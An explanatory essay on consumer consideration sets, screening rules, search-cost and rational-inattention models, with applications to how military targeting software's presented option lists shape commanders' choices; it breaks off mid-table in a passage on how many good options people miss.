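# Consideration sets and choice confined to presented options, with predictions for AI targeting aids

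## What a consideration set is

A consideration set is the group of options that a person seriously evaluates before choosing one. Marketing researchers developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s because shops offered far more brands than any shopper compared, and others have since applied it to travel and investment. The person chooses only from within the set, so they do not choose an option outside it even if it is the best one.

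Suppose a man has run out of deodorant and the market offers 32 brands, the number Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009) use in an example in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*. All 32 belong to his universal set, which is every option that could serve his purpose, whether or not he knows about it. The set also extends beyond deodorants, since a medicated soap or a visit to a doctor might serve him too, and he never gets a complete list of what it contains.

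A shopper's awareness set holds the options he knows of. He might recognise twenty brands if someone read the names aloud, but recall only three without a prompt. Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1991), in *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice*, would count all twenty, because they include a known brand whether or not it comes to mind on the day. They also allow brands to join the set when he notices them on the shelf.

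From these he seriously considers about four. He narrows them down with little effort by ruling out sprays and anything above a certain price. Each of these is a screening rule, a simple test that admits options to the consideration set or removes them. He compares the four more carefully before buying one, and may let a scent he likes make up for a slightly higher price. A rule that adds up merits, so that a strength can offset a weakness, is a compensatory rule.

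Real shoppers are less orderly than this. Shocker and colleagues point out that the sets can form at the same time, and that options come and go while the person is still deciding. For example, a shopper may think of a shop and immediately reject it because its staff are rude. They call the options that remain just before the decision the choice set, though many authors use one name for both this and the consideration set. They also concede that what researchers call the "process" of deciding may just be a more elaborate model of it.

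### Where the idea came from

Paulssen, in *The Consideration Set* (2000), traces the idea to John Howard's 1963 remark that a buyer would probably consider fewer brands than the market offered. Howard and Jagdish Sheth included it in their 1969 book *The Theory of Buyer Behavior* as the "evoked set", a term older papers use. In a summary written before the book came out, they describe the evoked set as a fraction of the brands a buyer is aware of, and a still smaller fraction of those on the market. Two buyers may have quite different sets. The brands don't have to come from one industry's product class, since a person who wants a drink may be weighing Sanka coffee against Ovaltine and Tetley's tea. Howard and Sheth call the brands "alternative courses of action", and their reasoning does not depend on the options being goods for sale.

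The 1969 book defined the evoked set in more than one way. Paulssen quotes a passage that defines it as the brands a buyer finds acceptable for the next purchase, while Shocker and colleagues quote another that defines it as the brands the buyer considers when contemplating a purchase. These sets can differ, since a man may find a dozen deodorants acceptable but consider only two. Later researchers added more definitions, and the disagreement still affects the numbers they report.

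Peter Wright and Frederick Barbour usually get the credit for the term "consideration set", which they used in a 1977 chapter on what they called phased decision strategies. In these strategies, a decision maker first filters the options by fairly simple criteria and then analyses the remaining ones in detail. An option can fail at either phase for different reasons, so a researcher who studies only the detailed comparison will miss every option removed by the filter.

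Market forecasters had a more pressing reason to care. In the early 1970s, Hauser and colleagues recall, companies tried out most new products in test markets that often cost between one and two million dollars each. To save that money, researchers built simulated shops and fed the results into models of choice. They soon found that the average consumer did not consider all the brands on the market, and that a forecast of market share came out right only if the model took this into account. Hauser and colleagues write the probability of a purchase as a product:

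P(choose brand *a*) = P(consider set *C*) × P(choose *a* from *C*)

Here *C* is a consideration set that contains the brand. Since people differ in their sets, a forecaster who wants the brand's share of the whole market has to add up this product over every set that includes it. The first factor can change the share on its own. Suppose 30 percent of shoppers consider a new deodorant and a fifth of those buy it, giving it a 6 percent share. If an advertising campaign raises the 30 percent to 60 and a fifth of those shoppers still buy it, the share doubles to 12 percent, even though nobody likes the deodorant any better. A model in which every shopper considers every brand would have forecast 20 percent even before the campaign.

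*The ASSESSOR Pre-Test Market Evaluation System* (1983) reports that one forecasting system of this kind had handled 450 new products over a decade, cut failures in test markets by almost half and saved about 100 client firms an estimated $120 million. People close to the product made that savings estimate, and the consideration set was only one part of the system. Still, *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) reports that people who ran such models thought the models' accuracy depended on predicting choices within consideration sets. It also cites an earlier analysis in which the consideration set explained far more of people's choices than their measured preferences did.

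In 2008 Buick tied with Lexus at the top of a well-known dependability ranking. Yet according to Hauser and colleagues, almost two thirds of consumers in California, and close to half nationwide, rejected cars from General Motors, Buick's parent company, without evaluating them. The company's investment in reliability could not win these consumers over.

### How many options people consider

Hauser and Wernerfelt collected set sizes from published studies and from the database behind ASSESSOR, where studies typically had 300 to 600 respondents. In their data, the number of brands available ranges from 6 to 47. The selection of their figures below includes both means and medians from published studies, but only means from the database.

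| Category | Brands considered, published studies | Brands considered, ASSESSOR database |
|---|---|---|
| Cars (United States) | 8.1 | – |
| Cars (Norway) | 2.0 | – |
| Beer | 7.0 (Canada) | 6.9 |
| Laundry detergent | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Soft drinks | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Coffee | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Shampoo | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Toothpaste | 3.1 | – |
| Deodorant | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Pain relievers | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Antacids | 3.0 | 4.4 |
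| Air freshener | – | 2.2 |

Most of the figures lie between three and six. Hauser and Wernerfelt's full list also has two lower entries for beer, 3.0 and 2.6, but these count only the brands people bought over a year or two, so they miss any beer that someone considered but didn't buy in that time. Their lower figures for tea and one of their two for coffee have the same flaw.

Estimates of how many cars a buyer considers vary widely with the measure used. Hauser and Wernerfelt give two to five cars in their text but 8.1 for American buyers in their table, citing the same 1983 study for both. Hauser and colleagues later put the typical number at five or six. In a 2021 study of dealership visits, Yavorsky, Honka and Chen found an average of 1.1. None of these figures can be treated as *the* size of a car buyer's consideration set, but all are small relative to the market. Hauser and Wernerfelt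 count more than 160 cars on sale and Hauser and colleagues more than 350, so even the highest figure is about a twentieth of what was available.

In *Choosing Among Alternative Brands*, Konstantoulaki, Kokkinaki and Rizomyliotis report two experiments in which consumers who were more involved in a purchase considered a relatively smaller set of options. Hauser and Wernerfelt argue that a small set can be rational, because evaluating another option takes time and effort. Investors also consider small sets. *Limited Consideration Sets and Financial Decision-Making* (Cocco, 2026) discusses work by Imas, Jin and Lü, who directly observed which assets retail investors had considered and found that these were a small subset of the assets they could have bought.

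### Sets that people form and sets that others present

So far, the person deciding has also narrowed the options. The man in the shop forms his consideration set from what he remembers and sees, using his own tests. He may do it badly, but he has some idea of what he ruled out. If the four options left disappoint him, he can go back and look at the sprays.

Now suppose that he stays at home and a friend does the shopping. The friend messages him from the shop, names five deodorants and asks which he wants. Those five are a presented set, meaning the options that another person or a machine puts before the decision maker. If he dismisses three at a glance and thinks only about the other two, those two are his consideration set. His consideration set will contain only presented options unless he takes an extra step, such as asking about a brand that the friend left out.

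A presented set can include options outside his awareness set, which makes it attractive. His friend may name two brands he has never heard of, including one better than any he would have thought of himself. The message may also omit his old favourite, which he could remember if he tried. If it omits a brand he does not know, he cannot add it from memory. Nor can he tell from the message how his friend chose the five, which may have been by price or by what was at eye level.

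The most important property of such a list is its coverage, the probability that it contains the best available option. Good judgement cannot make up for poor coverage unless it leads the person to look beyond the list. A presented set is not inherently inferior, since a pharmacist's five suggestions may well have better coverage than the set a customer would form unaided.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because somebody also decided what to put on the supermarket's shelves, but the shopper there can also draw on his memory and the other shops in town. Shocker and colleagues mention only briefly that people sometimes consider alternatives because others wish them to. They suppose that this happens mainly in industrial and family buying, where the buyer acts for others or has to justify the decision. In their account, the outsider's suggestions join a set that the buyer is already forming.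 A person who is given only a list is in a different position, which the consumer research described above hardly measured.

### Targets, nominations and courses of action

Military staffs routinely prepare lists of options for commanders, and some now use software to do it. A targeting aid is software that proposes targets, or ways to strike them, to people who decide whether to act.

In military doctrine, the word "target" covers more than it does in ordinary speech. NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, applies it to any area, structure, object, person or group that forces can affect physically or psychologically by lethal or non-lethal means. The United States recorded a reservation because it defines a target more narrowly, as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat and that planners are considering for "possible engagement or other action". Under either definition,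 something can be a target even if no one has decided to attack it.

A target nomination is a person, object or place that a person or program proposes as a possible target. A course of action is a plan that a commander could adopt, whether or not it involves a strike. Suppose an analyst nominates a house because a vehicle linked to an armed group keeps stopping there. The house is the nomination. The courses of action include bombing it tonight, watching it for another week, sending soldiers to capture the driver, warning the people inside, and leaving the place alone. All but the first are non-strike options, meaning any action other than attacking a listed target. A list of ten such houses therefore presents ten objects but may present no alternatives to a strike, even though the non-strike options all belong to the commander's universal set.

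American doctrine also provides for a no-strike list, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) added a discussion of how it relates to the target lists. A no-strike list contains things that forces must not attack. It is different from a list of non-strike options, which would contain things forces could do instead of attacking.

Commanders chose from sets of options presented by their staff long before software was involved. The student guide to joint targeting from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the work into six phases. It begins with the commander's objectives, so the commander has a say in what the staff looks for. Staff then develop and rank targets and analyse which capabilities could be used against them. The commander decides only in the fourth phase, after most of the narrowing is done. In principle, the commander can ask the officers who did the narrowing what they left out.

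A targeting aid may do part of the narrowing, and a commander short of time may have no other list of options. The options on the screen are then the presented set, and the commander's consideration set can't be larger unless something prompts the commander to look elsewhere.

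## The cost of evaluating one more option

Looking beyond a list takes time and effort, so people have reason to do it only if they expect to find something good enough to justify the work. Economists have studied this trade-off at least since Stigler (1961) asked, in *The Economics of Information*, how many sellers a buyer should visit when prices for the same item vary. Suppose half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller will pay $2.50 on average. The expected price falls to $2.25 with two visits and about $2.13 with three. Each visit takes roughly as long as the last but saves less, so the buyer should stop when the expected saving no longer justifies the time and effort of another visit. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A Stigler forte*, Stigler explains that someone who has already tried five car dealers might save only $5 or $10 by trying fifteen more.

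The effort of evaluating one more option explains why buyers don't look at everything, but it doesn't explain consideration sets. Hauser and Wernerfelt point out that a buyer who has finished searching knows which option is best and has no reason to consider any other next time. His set would shrink to one option, but the sets researchers have measured usually contain several.

### Why people keep several options

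Hauser and Wernerfelt get round this by letting the best option change from one occasion to the next. Their example is wine. They define its utility as what the buyer gets out of it after allowing for the price, and they split this into three parts:

utility = *v* + *a* + *e*

Before trying the wine, the buyer expects it to be worth *v*, perhaps because it is red and comes from France. Tasting it or asking an expert changes that expectation by *a*, which can be positive or negative. Even then, the wine's utility varies by *e* from one dinner to another, depending on the food, the guests and the weather. Evaluation reduces the buyer's uncertainty, but he can't know *e* until the occasion arrives.

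He also incurs two costs. The search cost, *s*, arises once, when he first evaluates a new wine. On every occasion, he also incurs the decision cost, *d*, of keeping the wine under consideration, which includes thinking about it, reading the label and perhaps storing it.

With *n* wines in his set, the buyer can pick whichever suits the evening. On average this gives him E[max(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)], the expected utility of the best of the *n*, less the decision costs of all of them. He should therefore add another wine that he has already evaluated only if

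E[max(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₊₁)] − E[max(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)] > *d*ₙ₊₁

The left-hand side is the average improvement in his best choice. A wine can pass this test even if he would rarely drink it. Retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin, might be worth keeping in the cellar because nothing else goes so well with Greek food, provided that he serves Greek food often enough. If he stops, the gain may fall below *d*, and he should then drop the wine.

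This rule leaves out the search cost because he has already incurred it. The search cost matters earlier, when he decides whether to evaluate an unfamiliar wine. The gain he expects per occasion must cover *d* plus a share of *s*, which he can spread over all the occasions when he might use what he learns. If *s* is 0.5 and he expects to buy wine ten more times, the share is 0.05 (ignoring interest). If he will buy only once, the share is the full 0.5. A search that is worthwhile for a regular buyer can therefore be wasteful for someone who buys only once.

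### A worked example

Suppose that the options' utilities are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Stigler gives the expected extremes of samples from this distribution in a footnote, and the table subtracts a cost of 0.15 or 0.30 for each option considered.

| Options considered | Expected best | Gain from the last one added | Net, at 0.15 each | Net, at 0.30 each |
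|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.43 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 0.41 | −0.34 |

At a cost of 0.15, the fourth option is worth adding because it brings a gain of 0.18, but the fifth brings only 0.13. The best set therefore has four options. At a cost of 0.30 even the third falls slightly short, so the best set has two. (The negative figures don't mean that the person should choose nothing, since someone who must choose can't avoid the cost of considering at least one option.)

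The best number of options to evaluate depends on the cost per option relative to how much the options vary. If the cost stays at 0.30 but the standard deviation doubles to 2, every gain in the table doubles, and the best set grows from two options back to four.

Hauser and Wernerfelt compared the model with data on how many brands people considered in four product categories. They assumed that the ratio of cost to variation follows a lognormal distribution across people, with most having fairly low values and a few having much higher ones. Among 299 deodorant buyers, the model predicted that 34 percent would consider three brands and 20 percent would consider four. The actual figures were 32 and 23 percent. The model passed a statistical test of fit in all four categories, but they report that it failed the test in some studies with more than 900 respondents. They also inferred people's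 costs from the set sizes instead of measuring them, so a different theory of why people stop at three or four brands could fit the same data.

The model also implies that if two brands are equally good, fewer people will consider the one that reaches the market later, because it has to improve on a set that may already contain the earlier one. An analysis of 129 brands found that the second brand in a market typically won 71 percent of the first brand's share, and the third won 58 percent. The model gives 71 and 57 percent, but Hauser and Wernerfelt chose its weights to match the observed figures and accept that critics could fairly call this fitting the data.

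### When a list makes some options nearly free

Suppose a targeting aid lists several options and shows enough about each that inspecting them costs almost nothing. Finding and evaluating an unlisted option still costs 0.30, and the full amount counts against this one decision. The best listed option is worth 1.0, roughly the table's value for the best of four.

An unlisted option helps only if it turns out to be better than that. If it is worse, the person can fall back on the listed option, having lost only the cost of looking. Writing *X* for the unlisted option's unknown value, the benefit of looking is

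E[max(*X* − 1.0, 0)]

If the person believes that *X* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this comes to 0.08. That is far less than 0.30, so looking isn't worth the effort. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, it comes to 0.40, and the person should look. Both options are equally good on average, and both are worse than the listed option. But the more variable one has a 31 percent chance of beating the listed option, compared with 16 percent for the other, and would beat it by more on average.

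Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved a general rule for searches of this kind. He pictured the options as closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. Every box has a reservation price, which is the prize in hand that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. If *c* is the fee and *X* the prize, the reservation price *z* satisfies

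*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

The searcher should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. For the two unlisted options above, the reservation prices are 0.22 and 1.34. The listed option is worth 1.0, so only the second unlisted option is worth seeking.

The option to try first may not be the one with the best average. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) simplifies an example of Weitzman's by leaving out interest. A company can develop either or both of two processes. The first costs 15 to develop and will save either 55 or 100, with equal chances. The second costs 20 and has a one in five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Starting with the second is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with the first, even though the first looks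 better by most standards. This is because the company doesn't need to develop the first if the second succeeds. Weitzman concludes that, other things being equal, people should look first at the options whose possible values are most spread out.

So an option unlike those on the list may be worth looking for even when one more of the same kind is not. However, a long list can make neither worth looking for. If the aid showed ten options that varied like those in the table, the best would be worth 1.54 on average. Looking for the more variable option would then be worth only 0.25, which is less than it costs.

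Stopping at that point can be rational even if something better probably exists. In the earlier example, the best listed option is worth 1.0. If there are also ten unlisted options, each with a standard deviation of 1, each has only a 16 percent chance of beating the listed option, but the chance that at least one does is 82 percent. The person still has no reason to look, because nothing indicates which one is better and the cost of evaluating each exceeds the expected gain.

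The decision to look further depends on what the person believes about the unlisted options. Someone who assumes that the software has already discarded the bad options might put the mean of the unlisted ones at −1 instead of 0. Looking then seems worth only 0.17, even with a standard deviation of 2. If the true mean is 0, this person gives up a search worth 0.10 after costs, and won't discover the mistake, because only looking would reveal it. Overrating the best listed option has a similar effect. If it appears to be worth 1.5 when its real value is 1.0, the apparent benefit of looking for the more variable option falls from 0.40 to 0.26.

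### How far the assumptions hold

The arithmetic above treats options as independent, but they often aren't. Two similar wines will suit the same dinners, so the second adds less than the value in the table. When two options have a correlation of 0.8, adding the second raises the expected best by only 0.25, instead of 0.56. If evaluating it costs 0.30, it is no longer worth adding. This strengthens the case for dissimilar options, since five near-copies may be little better than one.

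When options are correlated, examining one can also reveal something about others. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, give the example of a company that tests small versions of a language model before training a large one. If one combination of architecture and training method does badly, other combinations that share either part will probably do badly too. Likewise, a person who finds one unlisted option surprisingly good has reason to think better of similar ones. The figure of 0.08 leaves out this benefit, so it may understate the value of a first look.

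Weitzman's rule stops being optimal in these conditions, and nobody has a simple replacement. Bansal and colleagues study the version in which the searcher wants to minimize total cost. Their method keeps that cost within four times that of the best strategy that fixes its search order in advance, and no fast method can guarantee better unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The exact thresholds in the example above therefore indicate the direction of each factor's effect, but they are a poor basis for setting an actual search budget.

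Weitzman lists further assumptions that he considers unrealistic, including known search costs, no binding deadline and no aversion to risk. His model also assumes that the searcher sees the prize before accepting it, so the bad outcomes of highly variable options do no harm. If an evaluation can miss a serious flaw, the person may choose a bad option believing it to be good, which makes high variability a danger as well as an attraction.

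The hardest assumption to defend is that people know what they might find. Stigler conceded that a buyer in a completely new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so no idea how much searching makes sense. Hauser and Wernerfelt don't explain where the buyer's first beliefs come from, though they suppose that people pick them up informally, from advertisements or things they have heard. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that a rule based on reservation prices remains optimal for a large class of ways in which searchers might update their beliefs as they search, but they have nothing to learn from until they start.

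*Optimal Search and Discovery* (Greminger, 2019) comes closest to the situation of a person with a list. Its shopper knows of a few mobile phones and can inspect any of them at a cost, or discover phones he has never heard of at a separate cost. He can use what he already knows about each known phone to choose which to inspect, but he must decide whether to discover more based only on his beliefs about phones in general. Greminger finds that when the shopper discovers one phone at a time and the market is large enough, making discovery easier raises his expected payoff more than making inspection easier. A list makes both discovery and inspection easier, but only for the options on it.

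### Rational inattention

In the models so far, a person either leaves an option unexamined or learns enough about it to compare it properly. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, argues that these models suit a choice among many simple options better than one among a few complex ones. In his example, a person chooses between two bets on a display that contains either 47 or 53 red dots. One bet pays 20 if there are 47, and the other pays 10 if there are 53. The person can easily see both bets but has to work to find out which one will pay.

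Rational-inattention models, which grew out of work by the economist Christopher Sims, deal with this kind of choice. The person starts with beliefs about which state of the world is the true one, then decides how much to learn before choosing. Turlo, Fina and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Choice in Marketing through the Lens of Rational Inattention*, describe a buyer who sees a car's list price at a glance but has to make an effort to find out whether a discount applies. The buyer can stop halfway, with a better idea of the discount but no certainty. In the standard version, the person maximises

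expected payoff − *λ* × information acquired

where *λ* is the cost of a unit of information, and the amount of information is the average reduction in uncertainty. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, credits Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay with deriving the choice probabilities that follow. If *u* is an option's payoff in the true state, the probability of choosing option *a* in that state is

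P(*a* | state) = P(*a*) exp(*u*ₐ/*λ*) / Σ P(*b*) exp(*u*_b/*λ*)

The sum runs over all the options, and P(*a*) is the probability of choosing *a* averaged over every state the person thinks possible. If this average is zero, the person never chooses *a*, however good it would have been in the actual state. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) uses this to derive consideration sets from the cost of information, and gives conditions that determine which options the sets exclude.

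Suppose option A pays 1 in one state, option B pays 1 in the other, and each pays nothing otherwise. When *λ* is 0.5, a person who starts at least 88 percent sure that A is right drops B and chooses A without learning more. When *λ* is 1, 73 percent is enough. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) reports that, for a broader family of information costs, people also drop an option more readily when attention costs more.

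The number of possible states a person has in mind also limits how many options they consider. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves that, under a broad class of costs that includes the standard one, someone who distinguishes *n* possible states never needs to consider more than *n* options. A traveller who wonders only whether it will rain needs to consider at most two coats, however many are in the wardrobe. If she also thought about the wind, a third might be worth considering. People may therefore consider few options because they have not thought of many possible states.

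Wang cites laboratory experiments by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh in which people's choices were broadly consistent with optimal learning. Her own study uses data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. She estimates that workers took 2.6 percent of the tasks on offer. In simulations from her fitted model, they would have taken 8.9 percent if learning about the tasks had taken half as much effort, and 12.9 percent with full information. The model assumes that workers know how the tasks' value to them is distributed. The results suggest that people pass over many acceptable options because finding out about them is too much trouble.

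When someone chooses from a list, rational inattention mainly explains why they neglect options on it. The person in these models knows every available option from the start and is unsure only about the payoffs. The models therefore leave out options that nobody has mentioned, and reducing *λ* can't lead the person to consider them. Greminger's separate cost of discovery handles that case better. But an unusual option may be at a disadvantage even when it is on the list. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, extends the theory to cases where it takes attention to tell which option is which, and finds that people's choices then shift towards the characteristics most common around them.

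Neither approach explains how a person can decide that an option isn't worth evaluating without first spending effort on it. Hauser and Wernerfelt argue only that the formulas describe the average result of rougher judgements, not that shoppers calculate expected maxima. In Emenuga's *Filtering Down to Size* (2023), the person chooses a way to filter the whole menu instead of assessing each item, weighing the benefit of a larger set against the effort of examining it. A shopper who wants a banana may look only at the front row. This screening rule takes almost no effort to apply, but the shopper learns nothing about the bananas behind that row.

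## How screening rules and memory decide which options get in

A shopper who looks only at the front row of bananas is using a simple screening rule. Other rules take more effort, but they too test an option without weighing its strengths against its weaknesses. Researchers call these rules non-compensatory.

A conjunctive rule sets a minimum for every feature. A car buyer might require good fuel economy, a four-star crash rating and five seats, and drop any car that falls short on one of them. A disjunctive rule admits an option if at least one feature is good enough. If the buyer considers all hybrids and all sporty cars, a hybrid gets in even if it isn't sporty. Jedidi and Kohli (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers*, quote Clyde Coombs's 1951 description of both rules and treat them as cases of one rule, under which an option must pass at least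 *t* out of *m* tests. Setting *t* equal to *m* gives the conjunctive rule, setting it to 1 gives the disjunctive rule, and the values in between give rules such as "any two of these three".

A disjunctions-of-conjunctions rule uses several lists of requirements and admits any option that meets every requirement on at least one list. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a buyer who will consider either a hybrid that seats five or a sporty car that handles very well. This buyer would consider a five-seat hybrid even if it handled poorly.

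A lexicographic rule orders cars the way a dictionary orders words. The buyer ranks the features by importance, then ranks the cars on the most important feature and uses the next one only to break ties. Since this only ranks the cars, the buyer also has to decide where the consideration set ends, perhaps after the first five.

In elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky introduced in 1972, the buyer picks a feature, discards every car that lacks it, then picks another. In Tversky's version, the buyer chooses each feature partly at random, with important features more likely to be chosen, so the same buyer might keep different cars on different days. Many later researchers assume a fixed order instead.

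### Four flats and four winners

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat and has scored four of them out of 10 for size, location and quiet.

| Flat | Size | Location | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

Her choice depends on the rule she uses, and each flat can win.

| Rule | Flats left | Choice |
|---|---|---|
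| Add up the scores | A, B, C, D | A |
| Conjunctive: at least 5 on each feature, then add up the scores | B, C | C |
| Lexicographic: rank by size | D comes first | D |
| Elimination by aspects: quiet at least 5, then size at least 6, then location at least 5 | B | B |

The conjunctive rule removes A because it misses the minimum for quiet by one point. If she lowered that minimum to 4, A would be included and would have the highest total. C's total is only one point lower than A's, while B's is four points lower. Choosing either over A is a loss only if the total measures what she wants. If she can't sleep with traffic outside, a 4 for quiet may be a good reason to reject A however large it is, and adding up the scores would be a mistake.

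Only B passes all three tests in the last row, so their order doesn't matter if she applies every one. A researcher who saw only the result could not tell whether she had eliminated flats step by step or set all the minimums at once. The order does matter if she stops as soon as two flats are left and takes the one with the higher total score. She takes D if she tests for quiet and then size, C if she tests for location and then quiet, and A if she tests for size and then location. In each case B is the other flat left, but its total is lower.

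Conjunctive rules favour all-rounders like B, while disjunctive rules favour options with one outstanding feature. If she considers any flat that scores 9 or more on at least one feature, she keeps A, C and D and drops B. No set of minimum scores could produce that result, because on every feature B scores higher than at least one of the other three.

Jedidi and Kohli also allow for people who are unsure what they will accept. A buyer might be happy to pay $2,000 for a stove and refuse to pay $5,000, but have some chance of accepting a price in between. This makes it possible to see how quickly requirements add up. If an option has an 80 percent chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has a 99 percent chance of passing at least one, 90 percent of passing at least two and 51 percent of passing them all. With ten such tests, the chance that it passes them all is 11 percent. A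 long list of requirements can therefore exclude nearly everything even when each requirement is lenient. (Targeting software that reports an object only above a certain confidence level is applying a single test of this kind.)

### Do people really screen this way?

Hauser and colleagues describe a study at MIT in which respondents sorted profiles of 100 vehicles into those they would definitely consider, those they definitely would not, and those they were unsure about. They sorted the first 50 in silence and commented aloud on the rest. Then they looked through the piles again and explained their rules, which independent judges classified. Eighty-seven percent of respondents took less than eight seconds per vehicle, and 76 percent used a simple rule.

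Eight seconds is hardly enough time to weigh a car's features against each other, so the timing supports what people said about their rules. Their explanations are weaker evidence than the timing, because people can describe a neater rule than the one they followed. They also had less to lose by misjudging a card than they would by ruling out a car they might have bought.

Other researchers have found such rules when there was much less to sort through. In one study, respondents chose among only six cameras with seven features, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 92 percent probably screened the cameras with a non-compensatory rule. In two other studies, a lexicographic rule described 58 percent of people choosing computers and 56 percent of those choosing smartphones.

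However, a model that adds up feature scores often predicts people's decisions nearly as well as a screening rule does. In a test reported by Hauser and colleagues, respondents judged 32 handheld GPS devices, and researchers then predicted which of another 32 they would consider. Disjunctions of conjunctions predicted better than the simpler screening rules, but only slightly better than adding. This is partly because an adding model can imitate a screening rule. Suppose four yes-or-no features have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A device with only the first feature scores 8, and a device with the other three scores 7, so the other three together can't make up for the lack of the first. When researchers limit how much the weights can differ, the non-compensatory models predict better than the adding model.

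Two models that predict individual decisions about equally well can still imply different effects of a change. In the GPS study, the average scores favoured the Magellan brand over Garmin, so an adding model implied that a device would gain market share by switching from Garmin to Magellan. The screening model suggested that only 12 percent of respondents screened on brand, and that 82 percent of those preferred Garmin. If that is right, the device would lose share by switching.

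How researchers ask the question also affects the result. Respondents' sets were smallest when they marked only the devices they would consider, largest when they marked only the ones they rejected, and in between when they had to judge every device. This may be because devices they didn't get round to marking were left out under the first method and kept in under the second. Their decision rules varied less between methods.

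### When simple rules are most likely

People are more likely to use simple rules early in a decision, when there are many options with many features, when time is short, and when they are aware of how much effort the decision takes. Buyers who are familiar with the product also use them more, because they already have a rule to apply. People use simple rules less when they have only a few options, when the product is truly new, or when they are making the final choice among options that passed an earlier screening.

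Hauser and colleagues would expect a company that needs a high-speed printer to evaluate the few available models in full. They would expect someone on Best Buy's website, which listed 181 flat-panel televisions in March 2009, to start by filtering. The site's filters for price, screen size and brand make screening even easier. But online shoppers are often under less time pressure and can look things up easily, which makes simple rules a little less attractive.

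These rules often do little harm, because good features tend to come together. Cars with large engines usually have plenty of legroom and luggage space, so a buyer who screens on engine size will probably get those too. Hauser and colleagues argue that the best of a few sensibly chosen cars is close in value to the best on the whole market. The buyer loses most when an option breaks the usual pattern. For example, the rule removes a roomy car with a small engine, even though that car doesn't have the lack of space that usually comes with a small engine.

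### When people have to remember the options

A screening rule can apply only to options that the person sees or thinks of. In a shop, people can see many of the options on the shelves. Someone deciding at home where to eat has to remember the restaurants, and won't screen any that don't come to mind.

*Measuring consideration sets through recall or recognition* (2004) compared two ways of measuring which brands 670 households considered. Sets based on recognising brands were larger than sets based on recalling them, though some strong brands appeared more often in the recalled sets. People also seemed more sensitive to price and less loyal when researchers used recognition. Giving people a list of brands may therefore mislead researchers about how people choose without one.

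Changing what people remember can change what they choose, even if their opinions stay the same. Nedungadi (1990), in *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets*, found this in two experiments that made brands easier or harder to bring to mind, then measured which ones people recalled, considered and chose, and how they rated each brand.

Suppose a man likes café X better than café Y and goes to X whenever he remembers it. He always remembers Y, but he remembers X only nine days out of ten, so he goes to Y on 10 percent of days. If something makes him remember X only six days out of ten, he goes to Y on 40 percent of days. Someone who looked only at his visits might conclude that his tastes had changed.

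Hearing about an option's rivals can make people forget it. In experiments published in 1985 and 1986, Joseph Alba and Amitava Chattopadhyay found that people who had seen the names of some brands in a category recalled fewer of the others, and that drawing attention to even one brand could have this effect. This may be because the brand they have just seen keeps coming to mind when they try to recall others. Because the effect is on recall, it should matter less to someone looking at a full shelf than to someone choosing from memory.

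An example can also steer people's thinking. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reports an experiment on explanations rather than purchases. Participants guessed what an unknown place was from three clues: most people spent only a short time there, it had unusual smells, and it was open only during business hours. Those told it might be a bakery tended to add ideas such as a restaurant or a flower shop. Those told it might be a dump were more likely to suggest a chemical plant, a sewage works or a public toilet.

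The suggestion made little difference when people would have thought of that kind of place anyway. An unusual suggestion greatly increased the number of ideas like it and reduced the number of more common ones. The clues fitted both kinds of place equally well, so participants were not simply following the evidence.

### How many good options people miss

These memory experiments show which ideas gain at the expense of others, but not how many good options people miss in total. To measure that, researchers need a fairly complete list of good options to compare with each person's own list. Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma spent several years building such lists, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Gettys summarised the work in his 1983 report. *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) returned to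 the subject in a psychology journal.

Their main test used a problem the students knew well, the shortage of parking at their university. Each student played a representative to the parking committee and wrote down every action that came to mind, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers combined everyone's ideas, grouped near-duplicates together and had other people rate how good each action was, with the best one receiving 100.

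The average student thought of 11.2 actions, but only about 2.5 of them scored above 45, the level Gettys treated as good enough for a serious candidate. The combined list had 25 actions above that level. The table gives the six highest-rated actions.

| Action | Rating | Students who thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and campus transit services | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
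| Put more small-car spaces in student car parks | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park at a remote site and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
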